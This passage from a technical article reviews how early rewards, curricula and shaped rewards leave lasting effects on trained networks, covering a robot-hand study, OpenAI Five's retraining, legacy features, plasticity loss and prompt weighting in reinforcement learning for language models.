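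Wiewiora cites a general result of this kind by Koenig and Simmons (1996). If the starting values are below the optimal ones, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic tasks, starting values above the optimal ones reduce this to polynomial time. Since a potential is equivalent to a set of starting values, a badly chosen potential can also make the search take exponential time.

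### A robot hand that learned in different orders

Most robots need a neural network instead of a table, and their training ends after a fixed number of episodes. In *Curriculum Is More Influential Than Haptic Information During Reinforcement Learning*, Ojaghi, Mir and colleagues (2024) tested how much the order of the early rewards matters under these conditions. They trained a simulated three-fingered hand, palm down, to lift a ball 25 millimetres and keep it spinning there. The ball weighed 50 grams and had a radius of 35 millimetres. Unlike the hand with the cube, this one worked against full gravity from the start, although the simulation restricted the ball's movement to one plane.

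The reward at each moment was 0.51 times the ball's speed of rotation, minus 0.49 times its distance from the target height. Setting either number to zero removed that part of the task. Each run had 2,000 episodes of ten seconds, and the reward could change halfway through:

| Curriculum | Reward in episodes 1–1,000 | Reward in episodes 1,001–2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lifting | Lifting and rotating |
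| 2 | Rotating | Lifting and rotating |
| 3 | Lifting and rotating | Lifting and rotating |
| 4 | Lifting and rotating | Rotating |
| 5 | Lifting and rotating | Lifting |

Ojaghi and colleagues ran each of the five curricula 60 times with force sensors on the fingertips and 60 times without, using the same random seeds for every curriculum. In both conditions, the policy received the positions and speeds of the fingers and palm, but not the ball's position.

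Curricula 1, 2 and 3 have the same final reward, so they have the same optimal policies in the last stage. Their early rewards allow different behaviors. For example, while the reward counts only rotation, a ball spinning on the ground earns as much as one spinning in the air.

The three ended with substantially different combinations of skills. Ojaghi and colleagues measured rotation by the number of full turns, and lifting by the share of time the ball spent within four millimetres of the target height. Hands trained on one skill first learned the other less efficiently after the switch. With force sensors, those that began with rotation learned little or no lifting, and they ended up worse at rotation than hands trained on both skills from the start.

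The force sensors had a smaller and less consistent effect, improving lifting in curriculum 1 but reducing it in curriculum 3. The main pattern held for three other balls of different weights and sizes. In the journal version, *Curriculum is more influential than haptic feedback when learning object manipulation* (2025), Ojaghi and colleagues extended the tests to a softer ball and a cube.

Curriculum 3's advantage probably comes from what the hands had learned before training with the final, joint reward, even though it had twice as many episodes with that reward as the other two curricula. Its hands had largely stopped improving halfway through those episodes, after the first 1,000, whereas the hands from curricula 1 and 2 had reached a different result after the same number.

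Persistence was milder in curricula 4 and 5, where the hands partly kept the skill that was no longer rewarded after the switch. In curriculum 4, for example, they still lifted the ball to some extent, although the final reward gave them no reason to.

### Whether longer training would have closed the gap

Ojaghi and colleagues ran no experiment longer than 2,000 episodes, so their results do not settle this. The learning curves suggest that further training of the same kind would not have helped much, because skills changed quickly in the first 250 episodes after the switch and then levelled off for the remaining 750.

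However, the learning rate was falling at the same time. Ojaghi and colleagues multiplied it by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 over the first half of training, jumped to 0.49 at the switch, and fell to 0 again by the end. The factor was still 0.37 when the curves levelled off at around episode 1,250, so the declining rate can't fully explain the plateau, but it could have hidden slow improvement later.

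The schedule also gave more weight to whatever the hand learned first. The factor sums to 500 over the first half of the episodes and 245 over the second, so in curricula 1 and 2 the total learning rate was about twice as high under the early reward as under the final one. A finite total would also break the condition under which Q-learning forgets its starting values.

Raising the rate at the switch sped up the response to the new reward. In curriculum 5, the successful runs took 250 episodes to settle after the change, compared with 450 under an ordinary linear decline and 1,000 under a constant rate. Ojaghi and colleagues adopted the schedule partly for this reason.

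They suggest that learning may saturate because the network's capacity is limited, and that a larger network could in theory learn more. Capacity alone doesn't explain the differences between curricula, because all of them used the same kind of network. Another likely cause is the training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, and it learns from the current policy's own attempts, so a hand that rarely lifts the ball gets little experience from which to learn lifting.

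A better test would restart the learning rate and continue training on the joint reward for many times longer. If the hands from curricula 1 and 2 then caught up, the early reward would only have delayed them. If they levelled off again at different skills, it would be much harder to attribute the path dependence to stopping too soon.

### Learning the task before its costs

A misleading early reward can also help an agent escape a bad policy that the true reward encourages at first. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which a robot receives a reward for doing its job and a penalty for large actions. They first trained agents on the job reward alone, then switched to the full reward when the policy seemed to have settled. The comparison agents trained on the full reward throughout.

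They tried this on 15 simulated tasks, such as walking, running and spinning an object with a finger. The task reward was between 0 and 1 per step. The penalty was the average absolute value of the action's components, each between −1 and 1, multiplied by a weight. When the weight is 1, an agent that moves at random loses about 500 points over an episode of 1,000 steps. It can avoid this penalty by keeping still, which is much easier to discover than walking. The first stage of the curriculum doesn't penalize random movement.

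Without a penalty, the two kinds of training gave similar results. With a penalty weight of 1, many of the agents trained on the full reward learned only to avoid the penalty, while those trained with the curriculum did the job as well or better in nearly every task. The full-reward agents had the correct objective from the first step, and therefore the every-stage guarantee. They also spent more of their two million training steps on that objective, yet often ended with the worse policy.

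The evidence comes from only four runs per setting, and the curriculum did not always help. It made no difference where the agent failed to learn the job even without the penalty. In some tasks, a policy that had succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second.

Freitag and colleagues found a similar benefit with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while driving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. Both stages included a bonus for progress along the path, which they describe as potential-based. But like the bonuses for Jeon and colleagues' humanoid, it leaves out the discount factor, so it slightly changes the final objective.

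To find out what the first stage had contributed, Freitag and colleagues took three of the tasks in which the curriculum helped and, at the switch, either deleted the agent's stored experience or reset its network's weights. Deleting the experience had little effect on the final result. Resetting the weights made it substantially worse, even though the agent could still learn from its old experience with the new reward.

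## OpenAI Five and its retrained copy: how early training stays in a network

A network's weights can retain both harmful and useful effects of early training. The largest test of this, though it did not isolate the effect, comes from OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2.

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI Five learned by playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public.

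### Ten months of surgery

The task kept changing during those months. The game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI's engineers added heroes, items and observations and enlarged the network. They estimated that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project to 40 months. Instead, they carried the weights through more than twenty changes, a procedure they called *surgery*.

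Surgery aims to make the altered network behave exactly like the old one at first. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W, and the engineers want to add some inputs x_new, such as the time until certain creatures appear. They give the new inputs weights of zero, so the layer's output stays the same:

W·x + 0·x_new = W·x

Training can then change the zero weights if the new inputs prove useful. The engineers also tried to phase in new actions and rules gradually, from 0% to 100% of practice games, because a sudden change could force the agent to relearn large parts of its strategy.

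OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and the final network architecture from the start. The table gives compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Parameters at the start | 43 million | 159 million |
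| Final team spirit | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Final reward horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Final learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

Rerun used about 20% of OpenAI Five's compute and won over 98% of its games against the final version. It was still improving when the engineers stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had plateaued at a lower skill level.

The comparison can't establish that months of practice on outdated versions damaged the older network. The changes came in whatever order engineers built them or the publisher released them, rather than following a planned curriculum. OpenAI Five also started with a much smaller network, and its engineers experimented with its settings along the way, sometimes in a hurry before a tournament. Rerun used a simpler schedule based on what they had learned, and there was only one run of each.

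The two agents finished with different objectives, which depend on two settings, team spirit and the horizon. *Team spirit*, τ, controls how far the heroes share their rewards. A hero whose own reward is ρ receives (1 − τ)ρ plus τ times the team's average. The horizon determines how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before either setting had reached its planned final value. The longer horizon probably did not limit OpenAI Five's performance, since in a separate test a skilled agent improved when it resumed training with a longer one. But OpenAI Five's learning rate was a fifth of Rerun's, which may have contributed to the plateau.

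Rerun also had a curriculum, because its team spirit rose from 0.3 to 0.8 during training. Berner and colleagues found that low values worked best very early on, although the value they ultimately cared about was 1.

The older agent's history helped it in one respect. The Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. It can make rewards more variable and so harder for the agent to predict. When every item was available during the reproduction, the agents' skill fell as they began to use the Rapier. Their skill kept rising when Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment without the item. OpenAI Five had not had this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because it first encountered the Rapier after its team spirit had reached 1.

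### Image classifiers with different pasts

A cleaner test changes the early data and nothing else. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with image classifiers, where the network's choices don't affect what it sees next. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes through the data, or *epochs*. The last 1,500 epochs always used the full, correct training set. During the first 1,000, they altered the data in one of three ways and gradually undid the alteration:

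- *Dataset size.* The network started with a small fraction of the photographs and received more after each epoch. It saw the available ones repeatedly, so the number of updates stayed the same.
- *Wrong labels.* Every photograph started with a random incorrect label, and a fixed number of labels were put right after each epoch.
- *Noisy labels.* This worked the same way, except that the incorrect labels changed every epoch.

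| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% ± 0.09 | 14.8% ± 0.70 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19% ± 0.09 | 16.8% ± 0.70 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20% ± 0.08 | 19.2% ± 0.43 |
| Dataset size | 0.18% ± 0.08 | 23.4% ± 0.83 |

All four networks eventually fit the training photographs almost perfectly, but the ones whose early training had been altered made more mistakes on new photographs. Their accuracy on new photographs had levelled off, so more of the same training was unlikely to help.

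The dataset-size condition, the alteration that most resembles a curriculum, produced the worst result. The network started with a subset of the final training photographs, all correctly labeled, yet its test error was 58% higher than with unaltered data. The last-stage guarantee held in all four conditions, and training came very close to the best possible score on the training set. But many different networks can achieve that score, and the early data influenced which one training reached.

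Igl and colleagues explain this with *legacy features*. All the layers of a network except the last turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and the last layer uses those numbers to pick a class. A feature is an aspect of the photograph that affects the numbers. When the data change, a network tends to reuse features that already help instead of learning better ones. The damage should therefore come from features that are useful but not ideal, since useless features don't get reused and ideal ones do no harm.

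To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed share of alterations, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct set. They measured how useful the early features were by freezing all but the last layer after the first phase, retraining that layer on the correct data and recording its test accuracy. The early phase did little harm to the final network when this accuracy was only about 30%, but markedly reduced final performance when it was around 60%, so nearly useless early features did less damage than moderately useful ones.

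This pattern makes it unlikely that early training had mainly damaged the networks' ability to learn, for example by leaving units stuck at zero. If it had, the most heavily altered data should have done the most harm. Also as predicted, networks with moderately useful early features ended up relying on more features, presumably because each one generalised less well.

The result is awkward for curricula, because designers choose early tasks precisely for teaching things that are useful but incomplete.

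Whether damage from early training is permanent may depend on how training continues. Igl and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, as is common in reinforcement learning. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions under which networks learn new features early in training.

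### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Igl and colleagues mostly made the training data worse, at least while the alteration lasted. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used good data in different orders. The two small networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

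After 50,000 of these shared updates, the average accuracy gap within a pair was only 0.18 percentage points, but the two networks still disagreed on 2.9% of test images. Their internal representations had not become more alike since update 10,000. This longer test included only five pairs, and any two networks trained on different sequences of examples will probably disagree a little, so the task order may not explain the whole 2.9%. By comparison, the three hands that first practised lifting, rotating or both ended with visibly different skills.

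Larger networks may be less affected. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) compared image classifiers first trained on random labels with networks of the same size that had started on the real task. Small networks stayed substantially worse after the random labels, although they were large enough to learn the task well without them. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider. The wider networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the early phase.

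Spare capacity seems to matter, rather than size alone, since order effects persisted in language models of up to a billion parameters when the training data grew with the model. To counter these effects, Harwani and Zheng mix some of the later data into training from the start. On three text-classification tasks, networks with plenty of spare capacity needed little or no mixing, while the most constrained ones needed it in 20% to 30% of updates to recover most of the lost performance.

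### Copying the policy into a fresh network

If a network's features are damaged but its answers on the training data are good, a new network can learn from those answers. Igl and colleagues first tried this with the photographs. They trained new networks on the damaged networks' predictions, without the true labels, and the new networks matched the test accuracy of networks whose early training hadn't been altered. That isn't very surprising, because the damaged networks labeled more than 99% of the training photographs correctly, so the new networks had nearly the same labels as an ordinary network trained from scratch.

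The idea is more useful in reinforcement learning, where no list of correct answers exists and a fresh agent would have to discover everything again. Igl and colleagues' method, *Iterated Relearning* (ITER), works as follows:

1. Train an agent in the usual way.
2. Create a student network with random weights.
3. Train the student to match the agent's action probabilities and estimates of future reward, while it also learns from the rewards directly. The weight on matching fades to zero during this phase.
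4. Replace the agent with the student, continue training and repeat.

In the version used for the main experiments, the agent keeps learning while the student copies it, and both use the same experience. The policy the student copies therefore still changes slightly, but far less than it has changed since training began.

In a game where the agent crosses up to four rooms to reach a goal, ITER increased the return across twelve runs, especially on layouts with more rooms. In a box-pushing puzzle, agents trained with ITER learned much faster. Igl and colleagues also tested ITER on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game and tested them on new ones, with five runs per game. ITER raised the average test score. In Climber, performance improved on the new levels but not on the training levels, as the legacy-feature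 account predicts. In BigFish, performance improved on both.

The gains remained when Igl and colleagues added two standard methods for reducing overfitting. However, they had excluded games where they saw little room for better generalisation, so the average gain is weak evidence about games in general.

### Lost plasticity, early overfitting and narrowed exploration

Early training can also persist when a network overfits its first experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency *primacy bias* in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In an extreme test, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

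In a milder version of the test, an agent that made nine updates per step did poorly, but a fresh network given that agent's stored experience learned quickly, so bad data were not the main obstacle. Nikishin and colleagues therefore propose periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experience. For one algorithm, resets raised the typical score across a set of control tasks from 501 to 656, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

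Resetting the weights had the opposite effect in the robot tasks with a penalty for large actions, even though those agents also kept their experience. The two results are compatible because a reset removes whatever the weights contain. In the other case that was mostly overfitting, but in the robot tasks it was a working skill that was hard to learn under the full reward.

*Loss of plasticity* is the broader term for a network's declining ability to learn something new. A 2024 survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes explanations shifting from early overfitting to measurable changes inside the network, such as units that no longer respond, growing parameters and less varied features. *AltNet* (2025) calls the cause unknown and treats primacy bias as one facet of plasticity loss. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, describe several overlapping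 failures, none of which fully explains the loss.

For curricula, the timing of plasticity loss matters as much as its cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that the loss was greatest early in training. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks. Starting with a difficult task may be particularly risky. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four kinds of parking in both orders. Its results suggest that starting with parallel parking may have made the later tasks harder to learn.

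The third mechanism is narrowed exploration. As an agent becomes confident, it tries fewer alternatives and may never notice that one of them has become better. OpenAI's engineers expected this with Roshan, a powerful creature in Dota 2. Early agents had no chance against it and learned to stay away, so later agents that were strong enough to beat it would not have tried. During training, the engineers randomized Roshan's health between zero and its full value so that even weak agents could sometimes win.

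Narrowed exploration can also make the network itself harder to train. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that draw each action a from a bell curve with a mean μ, set by the network, and a spread σ. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the mean is

(a − μ)/σ²

A typical action lies about σ away from the mean, so the slope is typically about 1/σ. If σ shrinks to a tenth of its value, the slope grows about tenfold. Under some further assumptions, the sharpest curvature of the training objective grows in proportion to 1/σ², which here means a hundredfold. An update that was previously safe can then overshoot. In experiments with PPO, the algorithm that also trained OpenAI Five, σ had a significant effect on how much plasticity the agents lost.

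In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a related narrowing in a toy test meant to shed light on language models. They first trained a network on images in which some classes were much more common than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. This reinforcement learning reduced the share of images the network could get right within several tries, but did not reduce it for a network that started with random weights.

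### Path dependence on purpose

Path dependence can also be useful, and curricula rely on it. Supporters hope that a curriculum will produce a better solution than direct training, and produce it faster. In a train-scheduling task from *Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adaptive Train Scheduling* (2024), a standard agent scored 0.04 ± 0.07 without a curriculum and 0.19 ± 0.09 with one.

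In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the order of the examples overcomes a bad habit. People and small neural networks had to sort eight pictures of insects into two groups. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the pictures, and the other two were exceptions. Each learner saw 240 examples in five blocks, and the number of times each picture appeared did not depend on the order. The table shows how many learners had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test.

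| Share of exceptions during training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0% to 50% | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant at 25% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Falling from 50% to 0% | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues argue that both kinds of learner find the simple rule first and stop using the other features. In a network, an ignored feature produces almost no activity, so training has little signal to learn from when that feature becomes relevant. Gradually adding exceptions helps the network use the feature again. On this view, the curriculum mainly helps learners unlearn an overly simple rule, and networks that started with simpler representations did benefit more from it.

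The experiment doesn't separate early training from late training, because the three orders end on different mixes. Learners in the last row saw no exceptions in the final block and may have forgotten them. The ten-point gap between the first two groups of networks is also small for groups of about 70. The evidence on accuracy is stronger, because the rising share of exceptions improved the networks' accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings that Rubruck and colleagues tried.

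Curricula do not reliably help deep networks, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). In the research it summarises, curricula improved generalisation mainly when learning was hard, because the task was difficult, the network small or the regularisation strong. The textbook adds that designers often have no way to rank examples from easy to hard.

An early stage can also be useful even if the agent doesn't master it completely. Lillo and Cheney trained agents on a sequence of small grid worlds and found that the best policy for one task was often not the best starting point for the next, even among very similar policies. Their method keeps around 256 varied, competent policies per task, briefly tries a selection of them on the new task, and continues from one that adapts well. Agents trained this way learned more of the tasks than agents trained with methods that carry a single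 policy forward.

### Shaped rewards leave traces too

These mechanisms aren't specific to curricula. Igl and colleagues point out that an agent's training data change even when its task doesn't. As its policy improves, it reaches new states, and the returns it has to predict also change. A shaped reward affects both the states and the returns. It determines which states the agent visits early on, and so which features its network learns first.

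Even potential-based shaping can disturb a network if designers switch it off. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s), so a trained network's estimate is V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s). Many algorithms judge a move by its advantage, estimated as r + γV(s') − V(s). Just after the bonus disappears, the network still supplies the old values, and the estimate becomes

r + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = true estimate − [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)]

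The subtracted term equals the old bonus, so until the network has adjusted its values, the agent undervalues each move the bonus used to encourage by the amount of that bonus. At γ = 0.99, it undervalues a step from a potential of 1 to 1.1 by 0.089. The optimal policy is the same before and after the switch, but the agent may drift away from it in the meantime. Designers can avoid this by leaving the bonus in place.

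OpenAI Five's shaped reward stayed in place throughout training, but it was not potential-based. Agents earned a reward for each unit of gold they gained and kept that reward when they spent or lost the gold, much like the bicycle agent that was rewarded for progress but not penalized for riding away. In a small test, an agent with rewards based only on wins and losses learned far more slowly but still consistently beat a hand-written program. It seemed to play the opening less well than agents with the shaped reward.

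The engineers found one trace of an early reward experiment by accident. For a short time they had varied team spirit at random between games and fed its current value to the network as 128 learned numbers. They dropped the idea, but surgery could not easily remove inputs, so the numbers stayed in the network as constants. Much later, someone replaced them with zeros while debugging, and the changed network won about 55% of its games against the original.

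The leftover numbers had not limited what the network could compute, because changes to other parameters could have cancelled their effect. Training had never found the improvement. Berner and colleagues think this was because setting the numbers to zero helped the agent win more games but left its shaped reward about the same. They could not explain why zero was the right value. Changes in random directions always made the agent worse.

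## Choosing prompts for language models: what is optimised and what is reached

Many language models learn mathematics and programming through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model receives a problem (the *prompt*) and writes several answers. A program checks them, giving each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and training makes the correct answers more likely. This reward needs little design, so a good deal of research goes into choosing prompts instead.

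A prompt serves as the starting state, and the whole answer can count as a single action. Let p(x) be the model's *success rate* on prompt x, the probability that its answer is correct. The objective is the average of p(x) over the target mix of prompts.

The choice of prompts matters because of the way popular training methods compare answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and gives each answer the advantage

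(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At a success rate of 10%, all eight answers are wrong 43% of the time. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) had two models answer 1,000 training prompts 50 times each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved 34% of the prompts, and the 7-billion-parameter model never solved 26%.

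Many curricula therefore favour prompts that the model solves some of the time. Zhang and colleagues' method, SPEED, first draws four to eight answers to a prompt and drops the prompt if they are all correct or all wrong. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, train only on prompts whose current success rate lies within a chosen band. They keep re-estimating the rates because a prompt's difficulty depends on the model. In one of their runs, only 56 of 270 problems that started at medium difficulty were still at medium difficulty at the end.

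Without a checker, designers can't measure success rates, but they can measure the model's confidence. VI-CuRL (Cai and Sugiyama, 2026) scores a prompt highly if the model, while writing its answers, puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens (pieces of words). Each training step keeps only the highest-scoring share of the prompts, and that share grows until it includes all of them.

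A language model receives its prompt as input, so the hidden-fruit problem doesn't arise. If the model could also answer each prompt without affecting its answers to the others, one policy would be best on every prompt, and the choice of prompts could not make a worse policy optimal. But a single network has to answer them all, and improving it on one kind of prompt may make it worse on another.

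### What dropping prompts does to the objective

Cai and Sugiyama prove a bound on how far their filter moves the objective. Let β be the share of prompts that the filter keeps, K the average training objective on those prompts and D the average on the rest. The full objective is βK + (1 − β)D, while the filtered one is just K. The difference between them is

(1 − β)(D − K)

If the objective on each prompt lies between −L and L, then D and K differ by at most 2L, so the gap is at most 2L(1 − β).

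At β = 0.5 the gap is at most L, and at β = 0.95 it is at most 0.1L. In Cai and Sugiyama's runs, β was about 0.2 early in training, where the bound is 1.6L. That rules out very little, since any two averages between −L and L differ by at most 2L. The bound also doesn't depend on whether confidence is a good measure of anything, because it would hold equally for a filter that kept prompts at random or kept only those about triangles.

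So the result gives the last-stage guarantee for any filter that eventually keeps every prompt, but not the every-stage guarantee, because a prompt has no weight in the objective while the filter excludes it.

The bound also concerns the training objective, which differs considerably from the success rate. GRPO maximises a surrogate objective built from the advantages of recent answers. These advantages sum to zero within a group, so at the start of each round the surrogate is zero whether the model solves 10% or 90% of its prompts (apart from a penalty for drifting away from the original model). Two policies with nearly the same objective value can therefore have very different success rates. Once β reaches 1 the bound is zero, but the policy reached by then may still depend on which prompts came first.

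### Success rates under a transform

Selection by success rate has a neater description, because the weight of a prompt then depends only on p. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average REINFORCE update for a prompt is ∇p, the direction in which the success rate rises fastest. Suppose the designers multiply this by a weight w(p). By the chain rule,

w(p)∇p = ∇h(p), where h is a function whose slope is w

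Training then optimises the average of h(p) instead of the average of p. As with starting points, weighting a prompt amounts to rescaling its reward, but the weight now changes with the model's progress, and h is the total effect of that weighting.

A filter like SPEED's works as a weight of this kind. Suppose it draws four screening answers and keeps the prompt if some but not all of them are correct, and that training then uses fresh answers. The prompt survives with probability

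w(p) = 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

which is 87.5% at a success rate of 50%, 34% at 10% and 4% at 1%. Adding up these weights from 0 to p gives

h(p) = p − p⁵/5 − [1 − (1 − p)⁵]/5

This function rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 1. It is flattest at the ends, so raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 10% increases it about a fifth as much as raising the rate from 45% to 55%. SPEED replaces the prompts it drops with new ones, which scales every weight by the same factor and so doesn't change the direction of the average update.

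The transform is increasing wherever the weight is positive. That matters because an increasing transform never prefers a lower success rate on a prompt, other things being equal. Zhang and colleagues state that SPEED's own transform is increasing. Their preprint carries a notice from September 2025 that they are investigating an unspecified issue and that its results may change, but this point is easy to check separately. SPEED also trains on the screening answers, which changes the weights, yet they stay positive as long as there are at least two screening answers. (With only one, the answers are always all correct or all wrong, and the filter would drop every prompt.)

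Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the transforms for several standard methods. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p. If the group is large enough to estimate this accurately, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the transform is the function with that slope, 2 arcsin √p. Another common method averages the updates over only the correct answers and skips the prompt if there are none. Its transform is close to log p.

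Davis and Recht's general formula also gives a quick way to show that the transform never decreases. For a given answer, suppose s of the other answers in its group are correct. Let b be the weight the method would give this answer if it were correct, and a the weight if it were wrong. The slope of the transform is the average of b − a over the possible values of s. So the transform can't decrease if b is at least as large as a for every s, meaning that an answer never gets a lower weight for being correct.

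In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) choose a transform first and derive the weights from it. They require only that the transform be non-decreasing, which would permit flat stretches, but their examples, log p and powers of p such as √p, increase everywhere.

| Method | Transform | Weight at 10% success, relative to 50% | Weight at 90% success, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
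| Filter with four screening answers | h(p) above | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GRPO with large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Square root | √p | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm | log p | 5 | 0.56 |

All five increase, but they differ sharply in which prompts they prioritise. Under the logarithm, going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The filter gives very little weight to a prompt at 1%.

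The row for GRPO is consistent with *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shows that GRPO's updates are largest at a success rate of 50%. In that paper, the absolute advantages in a group of G answers sum to 2G√(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 50%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the sum would be 2Gp(1 − p), which has a sharper peak at the same point. GRPO therefore gives medium prompts the largest updates, but favours them less than the plain objective does.

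Designers can give a prompt more weight by multiplying its updates or by sampling more answers to it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the two methods have the same average effect. They differ in practice because if every answer in a group is wrong, there is no update to multiply. Sampling more answers makes such groups rarer.

A sharp cutoff is riskier than any of these smooth weights. One of Li and colleagues' curricula trains on a prompt only if three to five of its eight answers are correct. If the success rates were known exactly, the weight would be zero above 62.5% and the transform would be flat from there on, so a model that solved every prompt 63% of the time would count as optimal. The cutoff is less sharp in practice because each rate is estimated from only eight answers. At a true success rate of 90%, about 4% of groups still contain three to five correct answers, so the weight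 is small but not zero.

VI-CuRL is an exception because its weights depend on confidence. Two prompts with the same success rate p can have different confidence scores, so its objective can't be written as a function of p alone.

### When the weights matter

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that SPEED does not change the set of optimal policies. This is true if some policy solves every prompt every time. Any increasing transform of the success rate is highest when the rate is 1, so that policy maximises every such transform. Davis and Recht also conclude that the choice of transform does not matter, but they state the condition that the model is expressive enough and training finds the global maximum.

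Now suppose the model can't solve every prompt. The target mix contains two types of prompt in equal proportions, and the model's success rates on them, a and b, can take any values that satisfy a² + b² = 1. It can solve every prompt of one type only if it solves none of the other.

With equal weights, training maximises a + b. The best choice is a = b = 0.71, for an average of 0.71. If the designers weight the first type four times as heavily, training maximises 4a + b instead. The best choice is then a = 0.97 and b = 0.24, and the plain average drops to 0.61. The designers have not changed what counts as a correct answer, but even if training reached the exact optimum of the weighted objective, the model would be worse at the task they care about.

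An increasing transform can do the same when one type is harder. Suppose a² + 4b² = 1, so the model can reach at most 0.5 on the second type. The plain average is highest at a = 0.89 and b = 0.22, while the average of the logarithms is highest at a = 0.71 and b = 0.35. Maximising the average of the logarithms therefore makes the model better at the hard prompts but lowers the plain average from 0.56 to 0.53. A designer might well prefer that result, but it comes from optimising a different objective.

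If both types can reach 1 together, then a = b = 1 is optimal under equal weights, 4:1 weights and the logarithm. The choice of objective needs more care when they can't, and it isn't obvious in advance whether a given model can. In Li and colleagues' tracked run on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the average success rate on a sample of the training problems rose from 66% to 80% over one pass through the data. That is well short of 1, though more training might have raised it.

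Yu and colleagues showed that weights can change the outcome at realistic scale. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems. One used ordinary GRPO. A hard-focused version multiplied each advantage by 0.5/√p, and an easy-focused version by 0.5/√(1 − p), with p estimated from eight answers. The hard-focused version thus multiplied advantages by 1.41 for a prompt with one correct answer in eight, and by 0.53 for a prompt with seven correct.

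No version did best on every test. The hard-focused model did best on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, while the easy-focused one was marginally better at first attempts on two easier tests. All three transforms have their maximum at perfect success, so the weights would have made no difference if the models had reached it on prompts like these. Yu and colleagues' results don't show whether the network lacked the capacity to do well on both kinds of problem or hadn't finished learning.

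### Easy prompts first, or all of them at once

Parashar and colleagues argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2026) that ordering prompts from easy to hard improves the final model. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), Parashar and colleagues hold that the easy tasks teach skills that the hard ones build on. Zhu and colleagues dispute this in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, based on a controlled experiment.

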